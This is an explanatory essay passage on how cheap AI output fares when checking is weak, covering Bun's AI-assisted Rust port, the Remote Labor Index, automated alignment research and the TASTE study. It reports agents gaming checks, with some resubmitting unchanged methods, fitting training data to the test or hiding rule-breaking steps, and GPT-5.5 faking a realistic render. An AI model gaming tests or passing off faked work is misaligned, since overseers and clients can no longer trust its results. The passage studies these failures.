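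Such reviewers clearly help, but they are copies of the model that wrote the code and probably share some of its blind spots. Adding more will not help in proportion to their number, just as the nine judges were worth only about two. Sumner therefore read a lot of the code himself, comparing the old and new versions, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. Carlini, who used to break into companies' software to test its security, is uneasy about programmers releasing code they have never personally verified.

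### Code that nobody understands

Even correct code can be hard to maintain if nobody understands it. An essay on the website of htmx, a tool for building web pages, argues that making code easier to produce makes it harder to understand, because someone who writes a program by hand comes to understand it along the way, while someone who generates it has to read it afterwards, which is usually harder. Some enthusiasts reply that nobody reads a compiler's output either, but the essay answers that a compiler gives the same result every time and that programmers keep the source code, whereas they usually don't keep the prompts behind a generated program.

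In *Failing Faster*, the programmer Dave Thomas describes how quickly this can go wrong. He used Claude to add features to a drawing program he had written by hand over about eight years. The first week went extremely well. In the second, each feature took longer, and fixing one thing broke another, which broke the first again when he fixed it. Although Thomas had reviewed the changes as he went, he found duplicated code and a great many special cases. It had taken him 18 hours over five evenings to reach a state that he had seen teams reach by hand in about 18 months. He blames his own lack of discipline more than the AI.

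In the cost model, Thomas had let b rise towards 1, which is when regenerating looks most attractive, since a fresh version does not inherit the tangled code. However, he would first have needed a description of everything the program should do, and the same model might soon have tangled the new version too. A programmer can also have agents clean up as they go. Carlini had one agent merge duplicated code and another criticise the overall design, but the result was still far below what an expert would have written. According to a February post by Willison, Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers and programming languages, reviewed that code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that design and long-term care matter more now that AI can write the code.

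A port can preserve a team's understanding of its code if it stays close to the original. Sumner made the new code follow the old almost line by line so that his team would recognise it. The drawback is that the new program also keeps the old one's structure. A commenter in the forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* argues that a traditional rewrite would by now have produced code that makes proper use of Rust. In the commenter's view, Bun's owners have spent $160,000 to add to their technical debt and will have to spend more to remove it. Sumner agrees that there is more to do. About 4% of the code still switches off some of Rust's safety checks, and he expects this share to fall as the team reworks the port.

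The new versions of these programs are less than a year old, so they provide little evidence about the cost of maintaining generated code over many years.

### Behaviour that no test covers

Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks, yet Sumner knows of 19 things that the port broke, all of which his team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. For example, Zig always runs an instruction inside an "assert" check, but Rust leaves the similar-looking check, and any instruction inside it, out of the version that users get. One such instruction updated a list of files, so a feature that worked in the developers' test versions failed for some users.

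In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the old program had used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but presumably none of the tests did.

Users can also depend on behaviour that looks like a mistake. The old Bun ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files, but the new one crashed. People had files like this and expected Bun to read them, so Sumner's team restored the old behaviour. Someone describing Bun from scratch would probably not have mentioned the leftover byte.

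Losing old fixes can make software insecure. Cloudflare, a major internet infrastructure company, used AI to rebuild the web framework Next.js in a week and called the result highly experimental. According to the "Million AI Monkeys" essay, people found several critical security holes within days, including some identical to ones the Next.js developers had already fixed.

The best defence is to run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare what they do, as Ladybird's developer did. Any input can then serve as a test, and the old program's quirks count as correct unless someone decides otherwise. Sumner's team also tests Bun around the clock with automatically generated input. These tests have run the parts of Bun that read code and data files 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes.

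Regenerating code separately for each user makes the problem much worse. The same essay compares two personal assistants that connect to services such as email and messaging apps. OpenClaw has about half a million lines of code, while NanoClaw has about 500 and has a model add whatever connections a user needs. When someone discovered a way for a website to take over OpenClaw, its developers could fix the fault in one place. If 10,000 NanoClaw users each had their own generated version of a connection, a similar fault might be in only some of the versions, and someone would have to check them all. A shared set of security tests would help only with faults that someone had already found.

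These problems are likely to be worst in old systems at banks and government offices. Microsoft aims for "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" as it replaces its older programs. Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers can modernise several million lines in months. Sumner's port beat Microsoft's target rate, since 535,000 lines in 11 days is nearly 1.5 million a month. But as Orosz points out, Bun had an extremely thorough test suite and a motivated engineer who knew the program very well. An organisation without either would first have to run the old system and record what it does, including rare cases such as a calculation it performs only once a year.

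## Where cheap output does not make up for the weakness

The agents that ported Bun began with about 16,000 compiler errors and still finished in 11 days. Each test run cost little, nobody depended on the new program until it worked, and the old program defined the correct behaviour for the new one. Extra attempts help much less with work that lacks even one of these advantages.

### When another attempt is worth little

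Some results take a long time to judge. A model can write 50 lesson plans on fractions in a few minutes, but to find out which works best, a school has to teach them to similar classes and test the pupils weeks later. Until then it has only a teacher's opinion, and reading all 50 plans at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours.

A test can also be reliable but expensive. Suppose an AI company has $1 million to test changes to its training method, and each test costs $100,000. A model may produce a thousand ideas overnight, but the company can test only ten, so the other 990 help only if someone can tell which ideas are promising. If 5% of the ideas are good and the company picks at random, it has a 40% chance of testing at least one good idea. A researcher whose picks are good 20% of the time has an 89% chance.

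Other work allows only one attempt. A model can draft a hundred letters telling a company's customers that their records have leaked, but the company can send only one and can't take it back if it causes a panic. Testing the drafts on simulated customers helps only if they react much as real ones do. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a company leaves safety research to AI agents and eventually has to decide from their work whether its next model is safe. The paper argues that the agents could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong assessment without intending to deceive.

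Sometimes nobody knows at the start what to look for. Suppose a clinic wants to know why so many patients miss their appointments. The bus timetable may have changed, or the reminders may be going to old phone numbers. A new employee would find out by talking to receptionists and patients, whereas a language model could write a hundred reports based on the clinic's records and miss the reason in all of them.

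Models have become much better at discovering goals in games. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands one of its games, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, though ARC Prize had expected even a model that solved the games to need many more actions than a person. However, the clinic gets no signal like the one a game gives when a level is complete, and its patients may not answer the same questions twice.

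### Judging freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test on work that has no automatic check. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, and the median price was $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver a finished product.

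Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's. Each scores the agent's work 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, 2 if the client would accept it and it meets the brief as well as the professional's work does, and 3 if it is also better overall. The majority decides, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues chose an overall judgement instead of a checklist because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

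The judges agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because almost all the agents' work was bad at the time, and judges who rejected everything would have agreed completely. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents improve.

The best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects, in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. Fable 5.1 scored only 17.9%, but Anthropic reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

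Some of the improvement since 2025 is due to a more generous test setup. The original spending limit was $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July it was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents could work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each result until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

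Criticism and further attempts probably help most with obvious faults. In the 2025 tests, 36% of the agents' deliveries were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Another agent can easily notice these faults. Poor quality was the most common fault, at 46%, and is much harder for an agent to recognise.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace human judges with an agent. It adjusted the agent until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate on earlier models, then had it judge two newer ones. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the work it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake the realistic picture the client wanted. A judge has to open the 3D file in professional software to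 notice this, and agents are still poor at using such software. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is still useful for tracking progress.

People are better judges but cost more. They took an average of 11.4 minutes to check each delivery, so at $60 an hour, having one person check 20 attempts at a project would cost $228, more than the median project's price. They also had a professional's finished version to compare each delivery with, which a real client wouldn't have.

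Unlike on METR's software tasks, an agent's success rate on these projects does not fall as the work takes people longer. A skilled person can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but current models can't do it to a professional standard. Yet in minutes they finish some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours. This makes it hard to predict whether an agent will complete a project from how long it would take a person.

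The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see the effect, as when improving a website's search ranking. It is therefore weak evidence about work whose goal emerges along the way. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI that scores higher on this and similar tests to be more useful in practice, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

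### Finding fixes and choosing proposals

Two August 2026 studies by Anthropic researchers show how much models depend on having a score. In one, agents had to improve the behaviour of small AI models and could measure every attempt. In the other, models had to choose the better of two research proposals that nobody had carried out.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read what the others had tried, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Once a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours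 and tried between 44 and 221 methods per problem.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 40% on another scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. If it closes none of the gap on the second test, it scores zero, so an agent could not succeed by preparing for a single test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

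The agents' best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting faulty goals) of the gap. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents never saw, so the improvements did not come only from fitting the known tests.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for the same tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

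The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents had dozens or hundreds of scored attempts, so the result does not show that an agent's first idea is better than a researcher's. The agents' attempts were also cheap. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 plus the price of the training runs, while eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour costs $1,200. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers at another problem with a clear score, training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision.

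Agents sometimes pass a check without doing the task. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of their agents' 1,601 runs for cheating. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, built training data to imitate the test, or hidden a step that broke the rules.

Long runs are also hard for people to review. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at Arcadia Impact, which each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often formed the wrong impression, and the agents often misunderstood the purpose behind the number they were trying to raise.

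The other study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), removed the score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher rated one at least two points above the other and was strongly confident. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

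| | Fixing misbehaviour | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Measure of success | Share of the gap closed on deception tests | Agreement with an experienced researcher's choice |
| Feedback during the work | A score after each attempt | None |
| Model's result | 85% | 60% |
| People's result | 20% | 77% |

Guessing would score 50% on TASTE, and each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 was barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general agent benchmarks at the time.

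A judge who picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time does little to make up for a model's bad ideas. Suppose a laboratory has eight proposals, one clearly the best, and chooses by comparing them in pairs over three knockout rounds. A judge who is right 77% of the time has a 46% chance (0.77³) of picking the best proposal. At 60% accuracy the chance is 22%, compared with 12.5% for choosing at random. With 64 proposals and six rounds, the chances fall to 21% for the more accurate judge and 5% for the less accurate one.

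But TASTE is a fairly noisy measure of judgement. Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs chosen because someone felt sure about them, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see who was right. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* estimates that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and thinks that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

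Part of the models' difficulty also came from giving too much weight to the question each proposal answered, such as how to anticipate unforeseen attacks. Baig and colleagues had told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Some models also gave a different answer when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

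Fable 5 was the only model that improved consistently with more thinking effort, scoring 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum.

### Progress by small adjustments

Being able to check results easily is not always enough. In the easily checked AI research task from Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay, agents had to improve something that experts had already optimised well. They made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, spending most of their time on small adjustments and a lot of it waiting for experiments to finish.

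A search that keeps only immediate improvements works badly once the easy ones are gone. Ten adjustments that each make a program 0.5% faster make it about 5% faster in total, while a better algorithm might double its speed. But an agent searching this way will discard a half-built version of the better algorithm if it is slower than the old program.

Greenblatt had similar trouble when he tried to automate small safety research projects. The agents could do straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Their biggest weakness was taste, since they made poor choices and overrated weak results. He partly compensated by having them investigate everything more thoroughly, including a lot that wasn't worth investigating. That works when experiments are cheap, but the company with $1 million for ten tests could not afford it.

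Greenblatt has the impression that taste is improving substantially more slowly than models' ability to carry out long tasks. One explanation he suggests is that taste comes mainly from pretraining or practice in the same field, and doesn't carry over well between fields. If so, poor generalisation would be a direct cause of the slower improvement.

Progress may be faster than it looks, because people usually judge a model's work as either useful or useless. One researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 safety experiment in which two programs argue about which digit a picture shows and a third decides after seeing only six pixels. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but the number of requirements the models met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5.

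The final success can look sudden because an attempt must meet all 14 requirements at once. If a model meets each requirement independently 80% of the time, it meets all of them in only 4% of attempts. At 95% the figure is 49%, and at 99% it is 87%. The early attempts were also so poor that a program would have had almost nothing to grade, so the task might have seemed impossible to check automatically. Some work may look uncheckable now only because models are still bad at it.

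This is a good reason not to treat today's failures as permanent. But the evidence is one task with three attempts per model, and someone who knew the correct answer could list exactly what a solution needed, which nobody can do for choosing a research direction. METR's finding that models are getting better at designing tests also supports the view that the failures may not be permanent. TASTE supports this less, since almost every model scored close to chance.

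### Failures that an average conceals

Checking would cost less if people knew which answers needed it. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers an economic model of why they don't. Gans imagines all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and fills in the gaps as well as it can. The right answer drifts randomly from one task to the next, so the AI's guesses are least reliable in the middle of a wide gap. For a task at x, between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

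error = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

In the middle of a gap 2 units wide, this is 1 × 1 / 2, or 0.5. In the middle of a gap 8 units wide, it is 4 × 4 / 8, or 2. The average over a whole gap is one-sixth of its width.

Gans compares the known points to the piers of a bridge. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. The average they experience is

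0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

This is the *inspection paradox*. A test that weights every gap equally overstates how safe the AI is for someone whose tasks fall anywhere along the line.

In the model, using the AI is worth 1 − error/q, where q is higher when mistakes matter less. If q is 1, an answer is worth an average of 0.67 in the short gaps and −0.33 in the long ones. Someone who can't tell short gaps from long ones would lose an average of 0.13 per task by using the AI, so they are better off without it. Someone who can tell them apart gains an average of 0.13 per task by using the same AI only in the short gaps.

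Making the AI more knowledgeable doesn't remove the unevenness. Doubling the number of piers would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the long spans would still cover 80% of the distance. Repeated attempts don't help, because the AI already gives its best guess and lacks the knowledge to do better. Finding out from experience which tasks the AI does reliably can be slow, because real tasks differ in many more ways than position on a line. A new version might also have its gaps in different places.

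The model fits the experiment with consultants, who could not tell that GPT-4 was unreliable on the brand case. But it includes no measurements of real systems, and it assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly along the line. Companies train most heavily on customers' most common tasks, which should put more of those tasks in the short gaps. The inspection paradox would then be weaker for common tasks but remain a problem for unusual ones.

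### Whether slow learning delays automation

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel says he thinks the AI companies' plans have two main goals, automating office work and automating AI research. He argues that inefficient training is not a major obstacle to automating common office tasks, and he takes the companies' rapidly growing revenue as a sign of how much those tasks are worth.

The sixteenfold rise on the Remote Labor Index supports this view. Mazeika and colleagues add that AI differs from earlier machines, which could do only the job they were built for. When calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people could learn other work that calculators could not do. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, and had not simply been trained for the test, would probably be able to learn new jobs too.

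The case that AI will be slow to replace workers depends on the parts of a job where producing more output doesn't help. Patel argues that even software engineers keep meeting problems unlike anything in the training data. A company also can't learn what a particular client wants by running a thousand copies of a model. The Remote Labor Index mostly leaves out these parts of work. If they take up only a tenth of someone's week, AI could still take over the other nine-tenths, but a person would have to stay in the job.

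Opinions differ more about AI research. Greenblatt thinks that not much of it is both easy to check and free of the need for new ideas. Agents can already speed up some parts, such as writing fast code for a precisely described experiment or building internal tools. But much of the work requires expensive experiments or good taste. If a share s of the work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of

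1 / (1 − s)

Eliminating half the work gives only a twofold speedup, and eliminating 80% gives a fivefold one. To use expensive experiments better than the best human experts do, a model would need research taste at least as good as theirs. In spring 2026, Greenblatt thought this was at least several years away.

He also says the main reason to expect a large effect anyway is that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so engineers with mediocre taste who worked extremely fast could speed it up considerably. People would supply the ideas, and agents might then work on them alone for months. Sufficiently cheap and fast agents could also change how research is done, by running vast numbers of small experiments to find improvements. In March, Greenblatt estimated about a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading AI company would lose less by dismissing all its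 human AI researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020.

According to Patel, the companies plan to have automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency itself. In a small precedent, Chen and colleagues had an agent improve the training of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 2,400 training examples, the model came close to the released version on the ten kinds of misbehaviour they measured. Published methods for open models use hundreds or thousands of times as many examples, but they aim to improve much more than these ten behaviours. Training a model to behave better may also be easier than teaching it a new profession.

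The wider problem is partly suited to agents, because measuring how much data a small model needs to reach a given score takes little compute. Testing whether the same method works on a large model takes much more. If improvements usually carry over from small models to large ones, agents could look for a better way of learning through the kind of search they already do well. If they usually don't, each promising idea will need a large training run, and choosing which ideas to try will matter much more than how many the agents can produce.
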